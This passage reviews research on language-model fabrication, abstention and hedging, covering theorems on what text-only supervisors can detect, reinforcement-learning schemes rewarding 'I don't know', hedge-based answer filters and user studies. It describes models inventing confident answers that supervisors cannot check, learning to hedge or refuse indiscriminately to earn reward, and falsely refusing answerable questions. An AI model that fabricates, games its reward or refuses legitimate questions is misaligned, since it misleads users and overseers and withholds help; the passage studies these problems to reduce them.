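Penalizing invented answers requires someone to recognize them. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) argues that a supervisor who sees only a model's text often can't. Its example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The model should report the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't.

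They call a model honest if, with probability at least 1 − ε, it gives the correct answer when there is one and abstains when there isn't. Their first theorem shows that a model whose reply depends only on the question can't be honest in both worlds for any ε below 0.5. The question is the same in both worlds, so the model gives each reply with the same probability in both. With ε = 0.1, it would have to give the study's conclusion at least 90 percent of the time and abstain at least 90 percent of the time, which is impossible because the total would be at least 180 percent.

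The proof is sound, but its premise is stronger than it looks. A model's weights depend on its training data, and the training data depend on the world. If Dr. Yamamoto's study existed and many pages discussed it, training would produce a different model that could answer questions about it. The theorem therefore matters mainly for claims so obscure that the training data would look much the same whether they were true or false. Such cases do arise, and *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat nonexistent concepts much as they treat rare real ones.

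The definition of honesty is also strict. A model that replies "I don't know of that study" is honest in the ordinary sense whether or not the study exists, but it fails the definition if it does. The theorem shows that a model can't always have the answer, but it doesn't show that the model must make one up.

Their second theorem is about training. Suppose the model can now search for documents, so it could behave differently in the two worlds. The supervisor's budget for checking replies is too small to track down the study, so a plausible conclusion looks the same to the supervisor, and earns the same reward, whether or not the study exists. Training therefore changes the model in the same way in both worlds, and Mason and Anand conclude that it can't teach the model to answer in one and abstain in the other.

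That conclusion goes further than the proof. The version they checked by computer shows only that the two training updates are equal, and they argue the rest informally. A model might still learn to abstain on questions that the supervisor can check easily, and then abstain on ones that are hard to check too. They also exclude training on examples that people labelled in advance, with plenty of time to check them.

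### Which questions the theorems cover

The first theorem requires a question that has an answer in one possible world and none in another. The iPhone question doesn't meet this condition if the model knows when Einstein lived. He never owned an iPhone in any world consistent with those dates, so the model is always right to correct the presupposition.

Most of SelfAware falls outside the theorem for a similar reason. A question of taste has no single correct answer whatever the facts are, and nobody can yet know the fastest form of transport in 2050. The dog's dose can't be worked out from the question because the user left out the dog's weight.

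The theorem does cover presuppositions that the model can't check, such as the existence of an obscure researcher, book or court case. A hedge would be the right response in these cases, since the model is uncertain whether the question has an answer.

### Confidence that points the wrong way

Mason and Anand also asked four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, how confident they were in their answers. The models stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, which gave AUROCs of 0.28 to 0.36. Because these scores are well below 0.5, treating high confidence as a warning would still help detect fabrications, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.72.

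The result needs replication, because the paper gives little detail on how the models' statements were turned into scores. It also conflicts with the 0.75 that Pandey and colleagues found for stated confidence in newer reasoning models. But all the questions in Pandey's study had right answers, and stated confidence may work differently for fabrications about things that don't exist.

Stated confidence is a reply to a direct question, so it isn't in-dialogue uncertainty. Mason and Anand also tested hedging on 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions. They call hedging a weak signal and give no separate score for it, but no feature of the text, alone or combined with others, exceeded an AUROC of 0.70. The entropy of the model's token probabilities reached 0.76.

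On Llama 2, hedging had beaten the statistical measures. The choice of questions could explain the reversal, because 75 of the 100 unanswerable questions here concerned invented people, papers, events or citations rather than matters of taste or open debate. The entropy result is also hard to interpret, because one of the paper's charts describes fabrications as high-entropy and another describes them as low-entropy, and for citations the signal pointed the wrong way.

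### Abstain-R1: rewarding "I don't know"

Three teams have tried using reinforcement learning to train models to abstain. This method gives each reply a numerical reward and makes high-scoring replies more likely. The *Abstain-R1* team, at the University of Minnesota, published its results in April 2026. They started with Qwen2.5 3B, a small chat model, and first trained it to imitate 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model. In some of these, the larger model abstained and explained what was missing. They then trained the small model on mathematics problems, about 30 percent of which were unanswerable.

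Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards in the second stage were as follows.

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

Unlike the scheme Kalai and colleagues propose, this one deducts a point for admitting ignorance on an answerable question and nothing for a wrong answer. Suppose the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable, and would explain the flaw correctly if it isn't. Abstaining then has the higher expected score only if the chance that the question is unanswerable exceeds 60 percent. The scheme trains the model to spot flawed questions, but it still rewards guessing on hard, answerable ones.

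The team tested several versions on about 2,900 questions, mostly from parts of *AbstentionBench*. The refusals are replies of "I don't know".

| Version | Refusals, unanswerable | False refusals | Accuracy, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 50.4% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
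| Trained with no penalty for false refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |

Abstain-R1 refused far more unanswerable questions than the original model and also answered more of the others correctly. This comparison understates the drawbacks of abstention, because part of the gain in accuracy came from the extra training. The model trained without unanswerable questions is a fairer baseline. Relative to that model, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points and raised the rate of false refusals by 20 points.

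The model trained without unanswerable questions is also the best evidence here that guessing can become a habit. After training, it refused almost no answerable questions and only 4.4 percent of unanswerable ones, a smaller share than before. Its training penalized "I don't know" instead of just giving it no credit, which is harsher than the exam-style scoring that Kalai and colleagues describe.

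Much of the improvement did not require training. Five examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the refusal rate on unanswerable questions from 9.4 to 59.2 percent. The original model may have detected more flawed questions than its score reflects but lacked information about the form of reply the test required.

Gains were smaller on questions unlike those used in training. On Abstain-QA, a separate benchmark, refusals rose from 30.0 to 40.1 percent and false refusals from 15.3 to 16.8 percent. On SelfAware's unanswerable questions, refusals rose from 82.3 to 91.4 percent.

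The refusals did become more useful. Abstain-R1 both abstained and correctly explained the problem on 55.1 percent of the unanswerable questions, compared with 0.6 percent for the original model.

### Stopping when something is missing

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) looked at the reasoning trace. It first compared the reasoning and ordinary chat versions of six models. The chat versions did better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions did worse. This extends *AbstentionBench*'s earlier finding, which was based on two models.

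The traces suggested a remedy, because the reasoning models often noted within the first quarter of a trace that the question lacked information, and then carried on. In a study with 83 participants, people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write longer traces for the unanswerable ones.

The team's reward, published in September 2026, favors models that stop once they have noticed the gap. If a trace has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

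$$r = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \text{correct} - 0.5 \times \frac{n - k}{n},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model notices in its 10th sentence that a problem lacks a number. If it abstains after 12 sentences, it earns 0.92. If it abstains after 40, it earns 0.63. If it writes 40 sentences and then guesses, it earns 0.13.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four reasoning models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 percentage points on average, according to the results section (the abstract gives 14.7 percent). Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. The average reasoning trace shrank from 1,261 to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones.

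The efficiency term isn't needed to improve abstention, because rewarding correct behavior alone also improved it. That reward lowered accuracy by 2 points, and the traces stayed long. A simple length penalty also improved abstention but lowered accuracy by 9 points. The 3-point loss may understate the harm from the new reward, because the team describes it as a change in the accuracy of the answers the models provided, which might leave out false refusals.

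### GracefulRL: partial credit for giving up

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) came closest to testing the scoring argument. Its method, GracefulRL, gives 1 point for a right answer, *c* for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected score when the chance of being right is below *c*. Apart from a change of scale, this is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* = *c*.

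Ordinary reinforcement learning handled these rewards badly. With *c* = 0.4, one small model learned to say "I don't know" to every problem. Once a model almost always abstains, it seldom produces a right answer to learn from, and Arora and colleagues prove that the training signal shrinks towards zero. They therefore trained the model to maximize

$$(1 - c)\log P(\text{right}) + c\,\log\,(1 - P(\text{wrong})).$$

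The logarithm gives more weight to improvements when right answers are rare. Raising the chance of a right answer from 1 to 2 percent adds only 0.01 to the average reward, but it adds 0.69 to log *P*(right).

The new objective changes the incentive slightly, discouraging guesses that are unlikely to be correct without ruling them out. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p* whenever it tries. It maximizes the objective by always trying when *p* is at least *c*, and trying a fraction (1 − *c*)/(1 − *p*) of the time when *p* is lower. With *c* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.2, it should still try a quarter of the time.

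The team trained Qwen3 4B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five levels of caution, each with its own value of *c* and its own instruction, from "always attempt an answer" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model got 79.1 percent wrong at the least cautious setting (*c* = 0) and 8.9 percent wrong at the most cautious (*c* = 0.8). The share it got right fell by only 3.1 percentage points, from at most 20.9 percent. By these figures, about two-thirds of the answers it gave at the most cautious setting were right, compared with about a fifth at the least cautious.

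This is direct evidence that the scoring rule affects guessing, since the five settings differ only in the reward and the accompanying instruction. But all the AIME problems have answers, so the result applies to errors on answerable questions, not to unanswerable ones.

Arora and colleagues tested abstention on 8,220 questions from *AbstentionBench*, 44.7 percent of them unanswerable. The average F1 for abstention was 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 and 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. An ordinary chat version of a similar model scored 0.590.

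On these scores, the cautious model seems to do only a little better than a model that abstains on every question. Such a model would catch all the unanswerable questions with a precision of 44.7 percent, for an F1 of about 0.62. The comparison is approximate because the reported scores may average over the benchmark's 20 datasets.

The team gives no separate rate of false refusals on these questions, but notes that the model also abstains on answerable questions that are too hard for it. This is sensible for a model trained to avoid errors, but it means that "I don't know" no longer distinguishes unanswerable questions from difficult ones.

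### What such training does to hedging

None of the three teams counted hedges in the final replies, so the effect on in-dialogue uncertainty is mostly a matter of inference.

Abstain-R1 and GracefulRL teach models a fixed phrase for admitting ignorance. "Know" isn't one of the 76 hedges that Tomani and colleagues counted, so a bare "I don't know" would probably score zero. The count would then miss replies that used to express doubt through "might" and "unclear", even though the model had become more open about its ignorance. A filter could easily look for the fixed phrase instead.

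The figures for Abstain-R1 show how well that would work. A filter that flags every "I don't know" and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.5 plus half the amount by which the refusal rate on unanswerable questions exceeds the rate on answerable ones. This gives 0.45 for the original model, which refused answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. The AUROC rises to 0.68 with five examples in the prompt and 0.74 after training. After training, "I don't know" is therefore about as informative on these questions as Llama 2's hedge count was on SelfAware (0.75), and a reader can understand it without a word list.

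Training that rewards cautious wording carries a different risk, which is that the model learns to hedge everywhere. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a judge model that accepts hedging as abstention, so a model could in principle earn the reward on an unanswerable question by adding caveats to a guess. If nothing discouraged the same caveats on answerable questions, hedge counts could rise for both kinds of question, and the AUROC would then fall towards 0.5.

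No experiment here measured that outcome for hedges, but Abstain-R1 reports a close parallel for refusals. Its model refused 36.2 percent of answerable questions when trained without a penalty for false refusals, and 20.4 percent when trained with one. Mason and Anand argue the same about hedging in general, that a model can learn to include phrases such as "I believe" without getting any better at identifying which questions it can answer.

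A reward can discourage needless doubt by checking it against the answer. Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with an earlier method called RLCR, which trains a model to attach a confidence *q* to each answer. With *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y - (y - q)^2.$$

A model that is right with probability *p* scores best by stating a confidence of *q* = *p*, and scores lower if it sounds too sure or too doubtful. In practice, the larger of the two models tested became less accurate on AIME after about 400 training steps, even as its stated confidence improved. The smaller one only stated confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. RLCR also trains a number that the model gives on request. Training spontaneous hedges the same way would first require a reliable way to convert words into probabilities.

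Some of the doubt may move into the reasoning trace. In Arora and colleagues' printed examples, the model trained with GracefulRL writes that it is "not confident in solving this problem" and then abstains. A model trained in the usual way writes "Not sure" or "I'll guess" in its trace before answering. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens, but they fit the evidence that traces contain doubts the final replies omit.

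## Using hedging to filter answers

A developer can use hedging to hold back doubtful replies by building a filter with four steps:

1. The model writes a reply, which the user does not yet see.
2. A program scores the reply's hedging, for example by counting words from a list.
3. The program compares the score with a threshold that the developer chose using labelled examples.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the user receives the reply. If not, the user receives something else, such as a refusal or a clarifying question.

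Suppose the filter withholds any reply with three or more hedges from the list of 76. It would withhold "It is unclear which stock will do best, but I think a technology company might lead", which contains three. The user would still receive both an unhedged correction of the iPhone question and an unhedged claim that Einstein preferred black.

The filter has to wait for the whole reply, because the last sentence may contain the hedge that brings the score to the threshold. Chat assistants usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, so users would notice the delay.

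### The share of unanswerable questions

At one threshold, Tomani and colleagues caught about half of SelfAware's unanswerable questions and wrongly withheld replies to 10 percent of the answerable ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 questions.

| Unanswerable questions | Caught | Missed | Good answers lost | Flagged replies that were to unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 250 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
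| 250 (25%) | 125 | 125 | 75 | 63% |
| 50 (5%) | 25 | 25 | 95 | 21% |

The filter is equally accurate in all three rows. When half of the questions are unanswerable, it catches five of them for every good answer it loses, but when 5 percent are unanswerable, it loses nearly four good answers for every unanswerable question it catches.

If π is the share of unanswerable questions, the filter catches 0.5π of all questions and loses 0.1(1 − π). The two are equal when π is one sixth, or about 17 percent. But a developer may think that releasing an invented answer is worse than losing a good one. If it is *k* times as bad, and every catch prevents an invention, the filter is worth using when

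$$k > \frac{0.1\,(1-\pi)}{0.5\,\pi}.$$

If 5 percent of questions are unanswerable, *k* must exceed 3.8. A medical service might well consider an invented dose that much worse than a needless refusal, but a general assistant might not.

Some flagged replies already decline to answer, so flagging them doesn't prevent an invented answer. If the model declines 30 percent of unanswerable questions and the filter flags all of those replies, then in the 5 percent case the filter stops 10 invented answers and loses 95 good ones, so *k* must exceed 9.5 for the filter to be worthwhile.

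In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which an AI persona invented answers to unanswerable questions 52 percent of the time. Users accepted the invented answer in more than half of those cases, but not all of them.

The developer should raise the threshold where unanswerable questions are rare. If Llama 2's hedge counts follow normal curves, the 10 percent false refusal rate corresponds to a threshold of about five hedges. Under the same assumption, a threshold of seven gives a catch rate of 35 percent and a false refusal rate of about 2 percent. In the 5 percent case, the filter would then catch 18 unanswerable questions and lose 17 good answers. Real hedge counts probably include more very high values than a normal curve does, so the actual losses would be larger, but raising the threshold should still reduce them.

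### Setting the threshold

To limit false refusals to 10 percent, a developer collects answerable questions like those users ask, has the model reply to them, and counts the hedges in each reply. The developer sets the threshold at the lowest count that flags no more than 10 percent of these replies, then tests the filter on unanswerable questions to see how many it catches.

A small sample gives an unreliable estimate of the false refusal rate. If the true rate is 10 percent, a sample of 100 questions will typically show anything from 4 to 16 percent. With 1,000 questions, the range narrows to about 8 to 12 percent. The developer also needs an unselected sample of real questions to estimate what share are unanswerable, because the share in a labelled test set such as SelfAware depends on how the set was built.

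A threshold that suits one model and prompt may be wrong for another. If a new instruction made Llama 2 add one extra hedge to every reply, the AUROC would not change, because all the scores would rise equally. But under the normal approximation, the old threshold would withhold 20 percent of good answers instead of 10.

Often the AUROC changes too, and then a new threshold can't restore the filter's performance. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the confidence expressed in replies separated right answers from wrong ones, counting a refusal as zero confidence. The table shows AUROCs for three models on two sets of factual questions, with an ordinary prompt and with an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

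| Model | SimpleQA, ordinary | SimpleQA, told to hedge | NQ-Open, ordinary | NQ-Open, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 mini did far better than gpt-oss-120b on SimpleQA but worse on NQ-Open, so a developer who tested only one set could easily pick the wrong model. These results are for wrong answers, and the variation could be larger or smaller for unanswerable questions.

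The right hedging threshold may also depend on the subject of the question. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that people hedge more when discussing serious consequences, such as those of a bad financial decision, than when discussing a car breaking down. If a chat model has learned the same habit, a threshold set on questions about cars would withhold too many good answers about money.

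Each language needs its own word list and threshold. An English list matches almost nothing in a German reply, so a filter using it would let nearly every German answer through. Translating the list only partly solves this, because many languages also express doubt through verb forms or short particles that the translated list would miss.

As an alternative to word lists, Tao and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the confidence a sentence expresses, from 0 to 100, using people's ratings of hedged sentences. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 on the same task. It scored a whole test set in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes.

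The true error is probably higher than 7 points. The team discarded ratings far from the average and tested only on sentences that still had at least three ratings, which left 1,622 of the original 10,000. People presumably disagree more about the excluded sentences. Even with a better score, the threshold would still need to be reset, because models would still differ in how often they express doubt.

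### Inventions that contain no hedge

No threshold can flag a made-up answer that contains no hedges without flagging every other reply too. The filter also does not protect against harmful replies. On two sets of malicious prompts, the RLHF model's hedge count had an AUROC of 0.51 and 0.41 for detecting unsafe replies.

Semantic entropy can serve as a second check on replies that pass the hedging filter, since it flags made-up or wrong answers that vary from sample to sample.

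The second check takes more compute and adds false refusals. In the 25 percent case, 800 of the 1,000 replies pass the hedge filter, so sampling ten more for each would mean generating 8,000 more replies. If each check withholds 10 percent of good answers, and the two make their mistakes independently, together they withhold 19 percent.

A model that answers "black" every time passes both checks. To catch this, the developer needs evidence beyond how the replies are worded and how much they vary, such as a probe of the model's activations or a search that finds the relevant dates.

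### What to send instead of a flagged reply

| Replacement | Where it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Questions nobody can answer | Leaves a false presupposition uncorrected |
| Clarifying question | Questions that lack a detail | Wastes the user's time if no detail would help |
| Correction | False presuppositions | May dispute a sound question |
| Search | Facts the model does not know | May find material for a plausible but baseless answer |
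| The hedged reply itself | Matters of taste and open debates | May contain invented details |

Some flagged replies need no replacement. For example, a reply that explains why nobody can predict the best stock of the next decade is better than a bare refusal. A developer could have a second model check whether each flagged reply commits to a specific answer, and replace only the replies that do.

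For the rest, the right replacement depends on what is wrong with the question, which a hedge count does not reveal. Asking the model what is wrong is not very reliable. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 650 deliberately difficult problems. Each problem lacked a document, was ambiguous, or needed more reasoning than the model had done. The model had to choose between searching, asking the user and reasoning step by step.

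The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, chose correctly 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 49 percent. Always asking the user would have scored 38 percent. The models too often attributed the problem to the user's question. Llama 3 70B recognized 97 percent of the ambiguous problems but only 12 percent of those that lacked a document. In one case, a model was given a clear question about a Troye Sivan song and a document about a Ruth B. song of the same name. It asked the user which singer they meant when it should have searched again.

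These models are old, and newer ones may diagnose the problem better. The test also left out questions that nobody can answer, for which all three choices would be wrong.

A less obvious risk of clarifying questions is that people check the next answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by giving a two-week delivery time for a lock that had to be installed within a week.

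| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct answers unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty answers unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The assistant had tailored the correct answers to people's preferences, which partly justifies accepting more of them but can't justify accepting more of the faulty ones. People were also more likely to accept a faulty answer when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about (60 percent) than when it did not (43 percent).

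Asking for the dog's weight is still the right response to the question about its medicine. But if the model then miscalculates the dose, the owner may be less likely to notice, so the developer should filter the second reply too.

### How readers respond to hedged answers

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the web. Three of four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. The answers shown to the first group had no added hedges. In the second group, half of the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". In the third, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but".

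| Group | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by 9 points and lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9 to 74.8 percent. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The accuracy gain from first-person hedges came almost entirely from questions the AI got wrong, although Kim and colleagues planned that comparison only as exploratory.

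The researchers assigned hedges to answers at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more careful. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own web search for 34 percent of hedged answers and 23 percent of unhedged ones. Even when a wrong answer had no hedge, this group was right 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent in the group that saw no added hedges. A few hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. Hedges that appeared more often on wrong answers could help more.

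First-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, but hardly changed how trustworthy they thought it was. The experiment lasted about 20 minutes, so the longer-term effect is unknown. Ulmer and colleagues cite research on human speakers in which confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they proved wrong, while trust in people who hedged was more resilient.

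The wording of a hedge can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92 percent for "I'm completely sure it's". But participants in Kim and colleagues' study agreed with 73 percent of the answers that opened with first-person doubt. Those were full answers with links to sources, which may have outweighed the doubtful opening.

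Readers also interpret the same hedge differently depending on the subject. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it described deafness than when it described insomnia, even though the conditions were equally common.

Showing uncertainty as a number or a color has worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

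None of the displays improved accuracy, which was 66 percent without them and 62 to 65 percent with them. Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. Scores for each reasoning step made people check less often. They clicked a link on 32 percent of questions, down from 56 percent. The model was often overconfident, so the scores may have reassured people about wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' random hedges could not have reassured anyone this way, because they only added doubt.

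### How readers respond to refusals

Refusals are unpopular, even compared with false answers. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people 18 questions with a mixture of true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with the true answers, then the false ones, then the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

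Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. When people saw two refusals in 18 replies, a short reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 out of 5. With four in 18, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

A hedge filter would produce rates close to those 11 and 22 percent. At the rates Tomani and colleagues reported, it would flag 12 percent of replies if 5 percent of questions were unanswerable, and 20 percent of replies if 25 percent of questions were. A developer who replaces every flagged reply with a refusal might therefore find that explanations stop helping when the filter flags the most replies.

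However, all of Nahar and colleagues' questions had answers, so every refusal was mistaken. The stated reasons were that the AI had found too little or conflicting information. People might react better to an explanation of why nobody could answer the question.

Nahar and colleagues found that refusals did not, on average, have the hoped-for effect of making a system's other answers seem more accurate. But averages can hide opposite reactions, which *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) found among 455 people making financial decisions.

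The AI advised one group on all eight decisions and withheld advice from the other group on two, chosen at random from the middle of the session. The instructions presented the withholding as a deliberate policy of advising when it would help. Both groups received good advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to the recommended option.

| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
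|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as financial experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the others, taken alone, could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is unlikely to be due to chance. The changes cancel almost exactly when weighted by group size. Withholding advice could therefore be useful in a tool for people who consider themselves experts, but do little good or some harm in a tool for the general public.

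Users of AVA, an assistant for policy and development research, were similarly split in interviews. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), one user calls "I don't know" "half of the answer" and another threatens to use Google.

### Showing the hedge or withholding the answer

Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between showing a hedged answer and withholding it, if the group without AI answers stands in for people whose answer the filter withheld. Their figures for first-person hedged answers alone were 89.2 percent correct when the AI was right and 52.0 percent when it was wrong. The group without AI answers scored 77.9 and 64.7 percent on the same questions. If a share *w* of the flagged replies is wrong, expected accuracy is

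$$\text{shown} = 0.892\,(1-w) + 0.520\,w, \qquad \text{withheld} = 0.779\,(1-w) + 0.647\,w.$$

Readers do better with the hedged answer than with no answer when *w* is below about 0.47, and worse when *w* is above that.

Suppose flagged replies are wrong when the question is unanswerable and right otherwise. If 5 percent of questions are unanswerable, 21 percent of flagged replies are wrong, so the developer should show them. If 25 percent are unanswerable, 63 percent of flagged replies are wrong, and this rises to 83 percent if half are unanswerable, so withholding them is better in both cases. If the model already responds to many unanswerable questions with sensible caution, fewer flagged replies are wrong and the case for showing them is stronger.

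The estimate comes from questions that had answers. People who had no AI answer searched the web for 93 percent of these questions and usually found the right answer. Searching is less useful when a question is unanswerable, so withholding a reply without explanation might leave the user no better informed.

A hedge can also mislead people about the cause of the uncertainty. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 21 percent of the people who saw first-person hedges attributed them to the system's own limitations, compared with 7 percent of those who saw impersonal ones. Impersonal wording is closer to the truth when a question is unanswerable, but it did less to stop people from accepting wrong answers. Stating why the question has no answer would avoid this tradeoff, provided that the model or a search can supply the reason.
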